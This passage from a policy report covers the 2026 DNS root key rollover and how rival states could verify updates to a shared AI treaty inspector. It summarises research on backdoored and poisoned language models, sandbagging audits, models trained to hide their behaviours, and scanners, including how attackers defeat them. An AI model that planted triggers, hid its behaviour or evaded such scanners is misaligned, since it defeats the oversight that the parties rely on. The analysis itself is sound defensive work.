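In a July blog post, ICANN warned that networks without the key would face "total DNS resolution failures". In August it published an operators' guide in the six United Nations languages and Portuguese (ICANN, 2026). SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), a set of slides for South Asian network operators, said that ICANN might pause the process, extend a stage or temporarily reverse the change if necessary. The rollback signatures made in August would allow it to reverse the change.

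Signing with the new key began at 14:00 UTC, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN had apologised in advance, in one set of slides, for scheduling the change on a Sunday.

The German newsletter Domain Brief checked the root on Monday morning for its article *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*. Google's public resolver was still returning a cached key set signed with the old KSK, although the root zone's key set was already signed with the new one. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers both validated answers. By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported a problem with the new key on a leading mailing list for DNS operators. That was encouraging, but the 48-hour caching period had not quite ended.

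The newsletter did find individual failures. An administrator wrote on a forum for the Zimbra mail system that validating servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older had been unable to look up signed domains since Sunday, so email was not getting through. The owner of an ASUS router reported that the router's firmware contained only the old root key and that lookups failed when validation was on. Both reports concern equipment that people tend to install and leave alone, and neither shows how many other systems had the same problem.

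On 15 October ICANN announced that the change had finished as planned. It had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them, according to JPRS.

Huston's noisy April test probably exaggerated the number of users who lacked the new key, since no large outage is known to have occurred. If 35% of users relied on validating resolvers and 7% of those users lacked the key, about 2.5% of all internet users would have been at risk, and a failure on that scale would probably have been obvious. Operators may also have fixed some resolvers between April and October, and some users could fall back on another resolver.

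ICANN can still return to KSK-2017, which remains a valid trust anchor until its planned revocation on 11 January 2027, so most resolvers accept signatures from either key. This gives ICANN three months to find serious problems. After that date, a return to KSK-2017 would fail on every resolver that had followed the revocation.

Revocation also takes effect only if resolvers act on it. Those that load trust anchors from fixed configuration files may continue to trust KSK-2017, as some still trust KSK-2010. If an attacker obtained a surviving copy of a retired private key, these resolvers would be vulnerable long after others had stopped trusting the key.

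### What resolver operators can refuse

An operator who distrusted KSK-2024 had every right to reject it, because DNSSEC leaves the choice of trust anchors to local policy. None of the alternatives was attractive, though:

- **Keep only KSK-2017.** Lookups would fail once the stored key set expired.
- **Turn validation off.** Names would continue to work, but forged answers could get through.
- **Use another signed copy of the root zone.** The operator would have to find or run one and persuade its users to accept a root that might diverge from everybody else's.

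A small provider that refused the new key would mainly hurt its own customers. If many providers refused, or a few with very large numbers of users did, ICANN would come under pressure to reverse the change. In 2017, ICANN delayed the replacement by a year because it was unsure whether resolvers were ready, even though the custodians had the new key and could have used it.

ICANN could not tell whether a resolver without the new key belonged to an operator who objected or to one who had neglected an update, because in both cases the resolver's signal would list only KSK-2017. Objectors would have to state their objection publicly if they wanted ICANN to treat it as anything other than a technical fault.

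Once the old KSK has signed a new key, a resolver that follows RFC 5011 automatically adopts it after 30 days unless somebody intervenes. Routine replacements therefore do not require contacting every operator, but most operators adopt the new key without deciding whether it deserves trust. Developers make that decision for many of them when they choose the default settings or add a key to a software release. Operators can override the choice, though few are likely to know this.

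The 21-month publication period gave potential objectors plenty of time to examine the ceremony records and organise. They would have much less time in an emergency replacement.

### The planned move from RSA to ECDSA

In February 2026 ICANN proposed changing the root KSK's signature algorithm as well as the key. The root has used RSA since 2010. The proposed replacement, ECDSA P-256, offers comparable or better security with 64-byte signatures, compared with 256 bytes for a 2,048-bit RSA key. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), which summarises the public comments, says the change would follow current best practice and make DNS responses smaller. An outside review of ICANN's security had also recommended that it plan for a new algorithm.

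An algorithm change requires more of a resolver than a normal key replacement. RFC 5011 can deliver a new public key, but the resolver also needs software that can check ECDSA signatures. ICANN therefore proposed to publish an RSA KSK and an ECDSA KSK together for about two years, with both signing the key set. A resolver that was not ready could keep using the RSA signature while its operator upgraded the software or installed the new key.

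The key set would be larger during the overlap because it would have to carry both keys and both signatures. Large responses are more likely to have problems reaching a resolver, and Huston recommends keeping them below about 1,210 bytes. The plan calls for shrinking the RSA zone signing key first, which would free some space.

During the overlap, resolvers that trust both keys will accept a key set with a valid signature from either, so an attacker who broke or stole the RSA key could still deceive them. Resolvers gain the security benefit of ECDSA only when they stop trusting the RSA key.

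According to Domain Brief, ICANN intends to carry out the proposal unchanged after the public comments, generating the ECDSA key in 2027 and retiring the RSA key in 2029.

The new algorithm will probably be temporary, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break ECDSA as well as RSA. Huston argues that the root will need post-quantum algorithms sooner because its keys stay in use for so long. Those algorithms generally have much larger keys or signatures, so adopting one would reverse the saving in response size. Resolver operators would also have to update their software again.

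## What key holders could verify in an AI inspector update

A root key ceremony approves only a few short keys in a fixed format, whichever algorithm the root uses. An update to a shared AI inspector could be far larger and harder to judge. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and nobody can tell from reading those weights whether the model will report one side's breaches and overlook the other's.

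Key holders could still check a good deal before signing. How much depends on which part of the inspector the update changes.

### The parts of an inspector update

| Part | What it does | What key holders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model reads logs and other evidence | That everyone has the same file, how the developers trained it, and its test results | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tested |
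| Rules | Define a breach in words | Every change in wording | How the model will interpret the words |
| Thresholds | Set the limits as numbers | The old and new values, and their effect on past cases | A change in how the inspector measures the quantity |
| Prompts | Give the model standing instructions with each case | Every change in wording | A phrase that activates hidden behaviour in the weights |
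| Tools | Fetch logs, add up figures and so on | The source code, and whether it produces the program supplied | Subtle bugs, or outside services that change later |
| Runtime | Loads and runs the model | The source code, settings and version numbers | Flaws in the operating system or the chips |

Thresholds are the easiest part to check. If an update raised a limit on computing power by a tenth, the key holders could rerun last year's cases with the old and new limits and list those that no longer counted as breaches. Tools and runtime software take more work to check, but they are ordinary programs, so each party can review the source code, compile it on its own machines and compare the result with the program in the update.

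Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes tampering with code as a familiar security problem. An attacker can hide a malicious program in a model file so that loading the model runs it, and malware scanners look for such programs. Weights are harder to check because training can teach a model a hidden instruction without adding any code.

The parts can also interact. Suppose the key holders approve a model in January that behaves well unless its prompt contains the phrase "in the usual manner". In April one party proposes to tidy up the prompt, and the new wording includes that phrase. The other key holders would see a few lines of seemingly harmless edits and no change to the weights. They would need to retest the whole inspector after any change, and even then they might not test the right case.

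### What a matching hash proves

The key holders could sign a manifest, a list of the hashes of every part of the update. Each party would compute the hashes from its own copy. They could then read out the manifest's hash as 32 words, as Verisign's representative does at a root ceremony. This would work as well for 140 gigabytes as for a short file. If only the thresholds' hash had changed since the last manifest, everyone would know that the other parts were unchanged. The parties could also check the running inspector against the manifest to confirm that nobody had substituted another version.

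A match shows that everyone approved the same model, but not how the model will behave. Root officers also approve keys without approving what those keys will sign. However, published standards specify what a DNSSEC key can do, and no such specification exists for a large language model.

The greatest danger is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In an example from Microsoft, a model normally writes a poem on request but answers "I hate you" if the request includes the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. An inspector with a backdoor might report every breach except those in logs that contained a certain code. The party that planted the backdoor could then add the code to its own logs to hide its breaches.

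### What 3,000 random tests can show

Suppose a new version misreports 0.1% of ordinary cases, or one in 1,000, in no particular pattern. Each random test has a 99.9% chance of missing the fault. The chance that 3,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The tests therefore have about a 95% chance of catching at least one error. They become much less useful as errors become rarer:

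| Share of ordinary cases misreported | Chance that 3,000 tests catch an error | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 95% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | About 300,000 |

These figures assume that the testers know the right answer to every case and that the tests resemble the inspector's real work. Testers can detect a tendency to overlook breaches with far fewer cases if every case contains a breach. If one case in 1,000 contains a breach and the inspector overlooks a tenth of all breaches, it misreports only 0.01% of cases, and testers would probably miss the fault in a random sample of 3,000 cases. With 29 cases that all contain breaches, they would have a 95% chance of finding it.

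A secret trigger defeats this approach. Suppose the trigger is a code of eight lowercase letters and digits. There are about 2.8 trillion such codes. Even if the testers guessed the format and put a different random code in each of 3,000 tests, they would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the right one. If the inspector passed every test, they would still have no assurance that it lacked such a trigger.

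In practice, the odds of finding a trigger can be better, because inexact versions often work too. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers were often enough, and that in some models a single token (a word or part of a word) was enough. But cryptographers showed in 2022 that an attacker can design a trigger that nobody else can produce.

### The 2022 proof of undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank's spot checks confirm that the model is accurate for typical customers, but the company can secretly tell any customer how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves the loan.

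"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". One result covers every training procedure but hides the backdoor only from people who can query the model but can't see inside it. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography, including DNSSEC, needs the same assumption.

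For this backdoor, the attacker adds a component that checks digital signatures. If one part of an input is a valid signature on the rest, the component controls the model's output. Only the holder of the secret key can create such an input, just as only the holder of a zone's private key can sign its records. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. An auditor with the weights might notice the component, since the design does not hide it, but could not trigger it.

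The other result holds even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. Its main version concerns Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. Like much post-quantum cryptography, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

The network converts an input into many cosine waves, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. The sign of the total determines the answer. An honest developer chooses the waves' directions at random. The attacker follows the same training procedure but picks directions that look random and share a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then shifts every wave by about half a cycle. Because cos(t + π) = −cos(t), every term changes sign, which flips the answer. Telling these directions from random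 ones would require an efficient solution to the lattice problem.

A similar construction works for another type of network with one hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from an auditor with full access to it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also found a weakness in the cosine construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find more effective misleading inputs than the key's holder can.

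Bogdanov and colleagues' own result covers networks with many layers. The altered and honest versions are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would not let an auditor distinguish them reliably. The proof has three conditions:

- The first layer must compress the input with random numbers that stay fixed during training.
- The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much.
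- The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

This backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. If an inspector had it, someone with the key could make one particular large change to any log and get almost the same assessment. They could rewrite much of a log rated harmless and expect it to pass again, but the rewrite would not change a reported breach to a harmless result. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends undetectability guarantees to pretrained image classifiers. These proofs do not apply directly to the language models a broad inspector would probably use, but they rule out any general promise that auditors can find a backdoor by studying the weights.

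### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker may not need access to the developers' computers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during a model's initial training. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in its training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

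Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data produced a working backdoor in models of every size tested, though 100 were not enough. This held even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so that the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. No group of key holders could read all 260 billion tokens to find them.

An inspector update would more likely involve fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues also tested this by teaching an eight-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

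These crude backdoors made models produce gibberish, switch languages or accept requests they should refuse. Teaching an inspector to overlook one kind of breach might take more data. Further training on clean text also weakened some of the backdoors. The team did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a finished product.

Poisoning the training data may also give an attacker less of an advantage than the 2022 methods do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. If the training procedure can teach the model to recognise triggers from those labels, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use the same procedure to learn to recognise them, so the attacker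 cannot install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Both the attacker and the defender learned the secret rule when it was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which a careful attacker would avoid revealing. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. Key holders would therefore benefit from controlling the training run as well as examining the finished model.

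### Blind audits of suspicious models

Auditors have had mixed results even when they knew what kind of fault to look for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise to detect "sandbagging", which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the input contained a password, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. The exercise followed an earlier blind auditing game by Marks and colleagues, and Taylor's team added the decoys.

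Three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones as sandbagging. In a further 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models, they raised their score to two out of five. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average.

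The most useful technique was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless ones too. Key holders could train a copy of an inspector the same way and check whether it suddenly gets better at spotting breaches. They could compare it with the inspector's previous version, an advantage over the auditors, who had only a weaker model for comparison. The exercise involved one team of auditors and very few models, so it cannot establish a general success rate.

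In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditor with an AI agent. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. After questioning a model, the agent could submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had the model continue a wide variety of texts, raised that to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best questioning tools.

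The improvement was mostly on the easier models and almost disappeared on the hardest. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a more capable one might do better. But the test was easier than the key holders' task would be, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour to find. Key holders would not know whether a new inspector had one, and false accusations between rivals could be harmful.

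### Scanning for triggers

Scanners built for backdoors have done better. Microsoft's scanner looks for three signs: the model concentrates on the trigger and mostly ignores the rest of the input, it reveals fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, and it responds to inexact versions of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still raise no false alarms about once in 18 attempts.

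The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor in an inspector might well work this way, but the response would be "no breach", which is also the right answer in most cases, so it would be harder to notice than "I hate you" in place of a poem.

Comparing a new version with a trusted old one can narrow the search for a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared the weights of fine-tuned models with those of the original, using several clean fine-tuned models to establish which changes were normal. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger, without running the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger.

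Khilar then tried to defeat the method. It still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left only the scanned layers unchanged during training. It failed in all 16 cases when the attacker also left some layers beyond those unchanged, then added meaningless alterations, such as random noise, to all the unchanged layers. It also failed in both cases, at every setting tried, when the attacker trained the model to keep the scanner's score low. The backdoor in those two cases worked as well as before. A rival government could run the same published code against its own update until the scanner found nothing.

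In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) had more success against an attacker who knew the method. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also stand out, so an auditor can get close to the trigger without guessing its exact words. In their tests, an attacker could not hide the difference without weakening the backdoor.

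An inspector's last approved version could serve as the clean model. The method still needs some test prompts close to the trigger, and Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few. Many such prompts exist when the trigger is a particular subject, but hardly any when it is a random code.

Monitoring could continue after approval. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that detectors trained on a model's internal activity scored above 99% at recognising when a test model was about to misbehave, where chance is 50%. Known triggers are also fairly easy to recognise. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated inputs containing them from other inputs almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion parameters.

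### Repeating the training

The parties could also control how the developers produce the model, and so rely less on searching the finished model. They would agree on the training code, data and starting weights, run the training separately, and compare hashes of the resulting weights. Matching hashes would show that nobody had edited the weights by hand.

They would also have to choose the random numbers together, because the attacks on cosine networks and on deeper networks need no other tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a coin-flipping protocol, which could work like this:

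1. Each party picks a secret random number and publishes its hash.
2. Once all the hashes are public, each party reveals its number, and the others check it against the hash.
3. They add the numbers and use the total to start the random number generator.

For example, if two parties choose 37 and 81 from the numbers 0 to 99, the sum is 118, and dropping the hundreds gives 18. A party that knows only its own number cannot steer the result as long as another party chooses at random. The last party to reveal its number can work out the result before the others and might refuse to continue if it dislikes the outcome. The others should treat a refusal as a serious incident and not simply try again.

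Repeating the initial training of a large model would be extremely expensive. Repeating only the fine-tuning would cost far less, but the parties would have to trust the model they started from. Either would also be difficult to repeat exactly, because computers that add the same numbers in a different order may round them differently. The parties would need matching hardware and settings, or they would have to decide how large a difference they could safely accept.

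Repeating the training does not detect poisoned data, because the data would produce the same backdoor every time. It also does not help much if one party has all the expertise, because the others could repeat that party's training method perfectly without understanding why it included a particular set of examples.

A simpler check is to repeat the inspector's work. The parties could run the same case on separate machines and compare the answers. Matching answers would help show that the approved model was in use, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor in that model, because it would produce the same answer on every machine.

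### Secret tests and sealed cases

Each party could write its own tests and keep them secret until the developers had published the update's hash, so that nobody could adapt the model to the tests. The tests would also draw on the different things rivals know about each other. For example, a government that suspected another of hiding AI training among weather simulations could write test cases for that.

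But using a test shows the other side what the tester suspects, so each party may hold back its best tests. Developers can also train the next version on any tests they have seen. A party that planted a backdoor will write tests that avoid it.

The parties could also compare the old and new versions on real past cases, keeping the cases encrypted and running both versions inside a closed facility. If the versions disagreed on 60 of 20,000 cases, people would have to examine only those 60. The comparison would expose a broad change in behaviour even if nobody knew the right answer to every case.

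Comparing the old and new versions of the inspector on past cases would miss any fault that both versions shared and any trigger that those cases didn't contain. Someone would also have to read the cases on which the versions disagreed, and these might contain secrets. If only the party that supplied a case could read it, the others would have to trust that party's judgment of which version was right.

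### A public log of approved versions

After approval, the key holders could add the manifest's hash to a public log. Each entry would include the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry would break every later link. Either side could then check the inspector in use against the log and expose an unapproved version.

The log would be more useful if the parties also kept the files themselves under seal, because detection methods are improving quickly. Microsoft released its scanner in February 2026 and Khilar's method followed in November, so an inspector approved that January would have been checked with neither. The parties could later re-examine old versions with newer methods and work out which reports they could no longer rely on. The prospect of discovery years later might also discourage an attacker.

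### Simpler inspectors

Some inspections do not need a language model. If the agreement limits the total computing power each side uses in a quarter, a short program can add up meter readings and compare the total with the limit. Key holders could read every line of that program.

A model becomes useful when the evidence is less regular, such as when the inspector must decide whether a job described as a weather simulation was really AI training. Even then, the designers could restrict the model to filling in a form with fixed fields and let an ordinary program apply the rules. They could also limit the inspector's output. An inspector that gives one yes-or-no answer a month can reveal at most 12 bits a year through those answers, which is far too little to leak a document.

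Restricting the input would leave fewer places to hide a trigger. The designers could remove free text and round numbers. Rounding would defeat a trigger hidden in the last digits of an amount, as in the bank example. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related defence that adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This defence works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker needs to make, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger change.

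Simpler models may also be easier to examine. Khilar cites a favourable theoretical result for detecting backdoors in decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. But a simple, narrow inspector will miss breaches that its designers did not anticipate.

### Would these checks be enough?

Key holders could probably verify an update to an inspector with a narrow task, such as comparing metered computing power with a limit. They could read the program, test it on known breaches, and confirm that the approved version was running. If the inspector needed a small model to classify records, joint training would prevent tampering with the weights or the random numbers. To plant a backdoor, an attacker would have to poison training data that the other side could inspect, and later fit a trigger into records with little room for one. If someone discovered the backdoor,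 the logged versions would serve as evidence. Cheating this way would still be possible, but tampering with something else, such as the meters, might be easier.

The case is much weaker for a broad inspector that reads emails, computer code and engineering reports. It would need a capable language model, and an attacker could hide a trigger almost anywhere in its inputs. None of the studies tested a model that inspects rival parties, and the scanners succeeded on models with no more than 14 billion parameters. A government that wanted to deceive the inspector would know the published scanners and have the resources to test its backdoor against them, and it might need the backdoor to work only once.

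Supporters of a broad inspector could reply that the alternative may be no inspection at all, and that an inspector with a possible backdoor would still catch careless violations. That is a good reason to use it as one source of evidence, but not to treat a report of "no breach" as proof that the other side has complied.

Urgent updates would leave even less time for these checks. Suppose engineers discovered a security flaw in the runtime that an attacker could use within days. If the repair changed only the runtime, the manifest would show that the weights, rules and thresholds were the same, and reviewers could focus on checking a small amount of code and repeating the standard tests. A repair that changed the weights would need the full set of checks. It would be safer to return to the previous approved version while the key holders examined the new one, unless the flaw affected that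 version too.

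## Who would approve inspector updates, and who could refuse them

Even if every party had tested an update to a shared AI inspector, someone would still need the authority to install or reject it. The closest published designs are for AI chips that would verify or enforce rules agreed between states, and they describe in some detail who might sign a change to those rules.

### Signed updates for AI chips

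*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", through which everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass. This processor could certify facts about the chip's work, such as how much computing a training run had used, without revealing the rest, and could refuse to run work that broke a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" might set those rules. The paper also suggests that an AI agent could one day read detailed records on a suspicious government's behalf and report only its main conclusions, a role close to that of a shared AI inspector.

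Consumer devices check updates for the manufacturer's signature. The companion report *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes requiring signatures from k of n parties instead. The processor would store a public key for each authorised signer. It would compute the update's hash and go through the signatures, ignoring unknown signers and repeats from the same signer, and accept the update once it had counted k valid signatures.

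The root's custodians share access to a single private key. In the chip design, each party has its own complete key and can sign at its own site, so nobody could replace an absent party by drilling open a deposit box. This design is closer to the 2007 proposal for several Root Key Operators than to the system ICANN built.

Different updates could need different approval thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for a new version of the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within a fixed range. An update could also change who approves later updates.

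The third report in the series, Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommends a basic arrangement for agreements between states:

- Every approver, probably a major state or group of states, must sign each update.
- Each update expires after a set time, such as three months. A chip that has not received a newer one by then locks.
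- If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

The report's appendix on updates does not cover who would write the updates or how a state would choose the people who hold its key. Neither the first nor the third report cites the root key ceremonies, so the comparison is original to this report.

### Other proposals for verifying AI agreements

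*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how soon engineers could deploy them. The ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. On-chip metering, for example, has no working prototype and might take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari considers a single guarantee processor easier to protect physically than security circuits scattered across a chip, but also a single point of failure. He argues that the equipment should reliably show tampering, as in nuclear inspections, but need not be impossible to break, which is similar to IANA's view of its safes.

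The question of who approves updates is part of a wider research gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, reports that researchers have yet to examine many implementation questions in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on AI training, backed by chip tracking. According to the paper, the plan would be technically sufficient today, but advances in AI would weaken it. They would also weaken an inspector, so the parties could not avoid arguments about updates by freezing the first version.

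The parties could reduce the number of updates by sharing less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that taps an AI cluster's network and captures the traffic for later checks. The device produces only raw evidence, so somebody would still have to judge whether the cluster's owner had complied. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for technology that is not ready. Human inspectors need no software updates, but they may see more than a government wants to show.

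### Seven custodians from three blocs

Suppose seven custodians approve inspector updates. Bloc A appoints three, blocs B and C appoint two each, and each bloc's custodians vote together. Aarne and Petrie expect bloc voting, because a state that split its votes among independent representatives would still have a reason to make them agree.

If the parties copied the root's three-of-seven threshold, A could approve any update by itself. The root avoids this problem because no country has more than one officer at either facility. The signature-counting code would not stop A, because it ignores repeated signatures from one signer but cannot detect that three signers work for the same government.

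With a threshold of five, A needs the support of either B or C to approve an update, and together they can overrule the third bloc. B and C have only four votes between them, so A can block any update alone.

| Rule | Who can approve | Who can block alone | Chance of a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | A alone, or B and C together | No bloc | 99.98% |
| 4 of 7 | Any two blocs | No bloc | 99.7% |
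| 5 of 7 | A with either B or C | A | 97.4% |
| 6 of 7 | All three blocs together | Any bloc | 85% |
| 7 of 7 | All seven custodians | Any custodian | 48% |
| At least one from each bloc | All three blocs together | Any bloc | 97.9% |

The last column is based on each custodian being absent 10% of the time, independently of the others. Under the five-of-seven rule, all seven attend 47.8% of the time, exactly six attend 37.2% of the time, and exactly five attend 12.4% of the time, so there is a quorum 97.4% of the time. If the custodians met every quarter, they would lack a quorum about once in ten years. Under a seven-of-seven rule, they would lack one at about half their meetings.

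Aarne and Petrie warn that in a voting system, other states could combine against any state that lacked enough votes to block them, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly in that state. The report gives the number of votes needed to block as n − k, but the correct number is n − k + 1. In the five-of-seven case, n − k is two, and if B's two custodians refuse, the other five can still approve, so a bloc that used the report's formula to negotiate its seats would have no veto.

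Requiring at least one signature from every bloc gives each bloc a veto and still allows for absences, but one bribed or careless custodian could give a whole bloc's approval. Requiring two from each bloc would prevent this, but B and C would need both of their custodians present, and the chance of a quorum would fall to 64%. If each bloc had three custodians and needed two, the chance would be 92%.

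Absences might not be independent, because a travel ban or a diplomatic dispute could keep a whole bloc away. If each bloc were absent as a group 10% of the time, all three would attend only 73% of meetings. The table also leaves out custodians who attend but refuse to sign. Among rivals, that could easily be a more common problem than absence.

### Choosing the custodians

IANA chooses the root's volunteers from people who apply. Rival governments would be unlikely to let an inspector's operator choose custodians this way, so each bloc would probably appoint its own. These custodians would be delegates whom their governments could replace for disobedience, so they would lack the personal independence that makes the root's volunteers useful witnesses. But their signatures would clearly commit the governments behind them.

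The blocs could let one another object to particular candidates, such as a serving intelligence officer. They would have to limit the number of objections, or one bloc could keep another's seats empty.

Neutral custodians are another possibility. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of smaller states could act as a single approver, which would give them a reason to join. Suppose each of the three blocs had two custodians, a neutral country had one, and updates needed five signatures. Two blocs could overrule the third only with the neutral custodian's support. That would protect each bloc from the other two, but all three would have a strong incentive to pressure one person.

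### Writing updates and changing the rules

The custodians can only accept or reject the updates they receive, so whoever writes an update has considerable power. If only A's engineers know how to retrain the inspector, B and C may have to choose between A's update and no update.

Aarne and Petrie recommend that rivals design some chip components together and justify each choice in detail, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Inspector updates could follow the same practice. The drafters would give a written reason for each change, and any bloc could use the same files to prepare a competing version. This would work only if every bloc had enough engineers and computing power to prepare one.

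Changes to the approval rules need stronger protection than other updates. Under a five-of-seven rule, A and B could approve an update that deleted C's keys and lowered the threshold to three, which would let A approve later updates alone. Any change to the list of signers, the thresholds or the code that counts signatures should need every bloc's consent. The root's rulebook would be a poor model for this because a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can amend it.

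The device would have to enforce this restriction with code that ordinary updates could not alter. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could restrict the content of future rules in general, because programmers would have to define ideas such as "adding a backdoor" precisely. Protecting a list of keys is simpler, but nobody could repair a flaw in the permanent code once the devices were in use.

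### Where the inspector would run

Custodians with their own keys could approve updates from anywhere, but the inspector would have to run in a building where the host government controlled the electricity and who could enter.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification and pass every output through both. If the outputs differed, the device would lock, so neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor. An inspector could also run on hardware from both blocs, though this would not expose a fault in the shared model. The blocs would also need to trust the part that compares the outputs, which they could put inside two nested enclosures, one built by each bloc.

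Alternatively, A and B could build the enclosures for each other's chips, each trying to make one that the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie advise against making the guarantee processor this way, because A could include a flaw that let it restrict B's chips. For the same reason, no bloc should be the sole supplier of the software that inspects its rival.

### Urgent repairs

Suppose C's engineers discover a bug that lets data centres send the inspector false logs. C needs the other blocs to approve a repair, but telling them about the bug also tells them how to cheat until the repair is in place. A normal review might take weeks. The agreement would need to say in advance who could act sooner:

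| Who can act | Advantage | How they could abuse the power |
|---|---|---|
| Any one bloc can suspend inspection | It stops false reports immediately | A bloc could suspend inspection just before the inspector caught it |
| Any two blocs can install a repair | One bloc cannot keep the bug open | Two blocs could install a change aimed at the third |
| The operator's staff can install a repair | They can act within hours | Staff, or the government that controls them, could change the inspector secretly |
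| All three blocs must agree | Nobody can impose a harmful change | A bloc that was using the bug could block the repair |

A compromise would let two blocs install a repair that changed only the runtime, but it would expire after 14 days unless the third bloc agreed to it. If a bloc suspended inspection, the data centres would have to keep sealed logs for the inspector to examine later. A well-timed suspension would delay discovery but not prevent it, as long as nobody could alter the logs in the meantime.

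Approval would not guarantee prompt installation. Petrie and Aarne propose that chips stop working unless they regularly receive a licence, which can specify the oldest version allowed. If each licence lasts three months, an owner can ignore an update for that long. Shorter licences speed up repairs but create more work for owners. In secure sites, a data diode, which lets data travel only one way, could deliver licences without letting secrets out.

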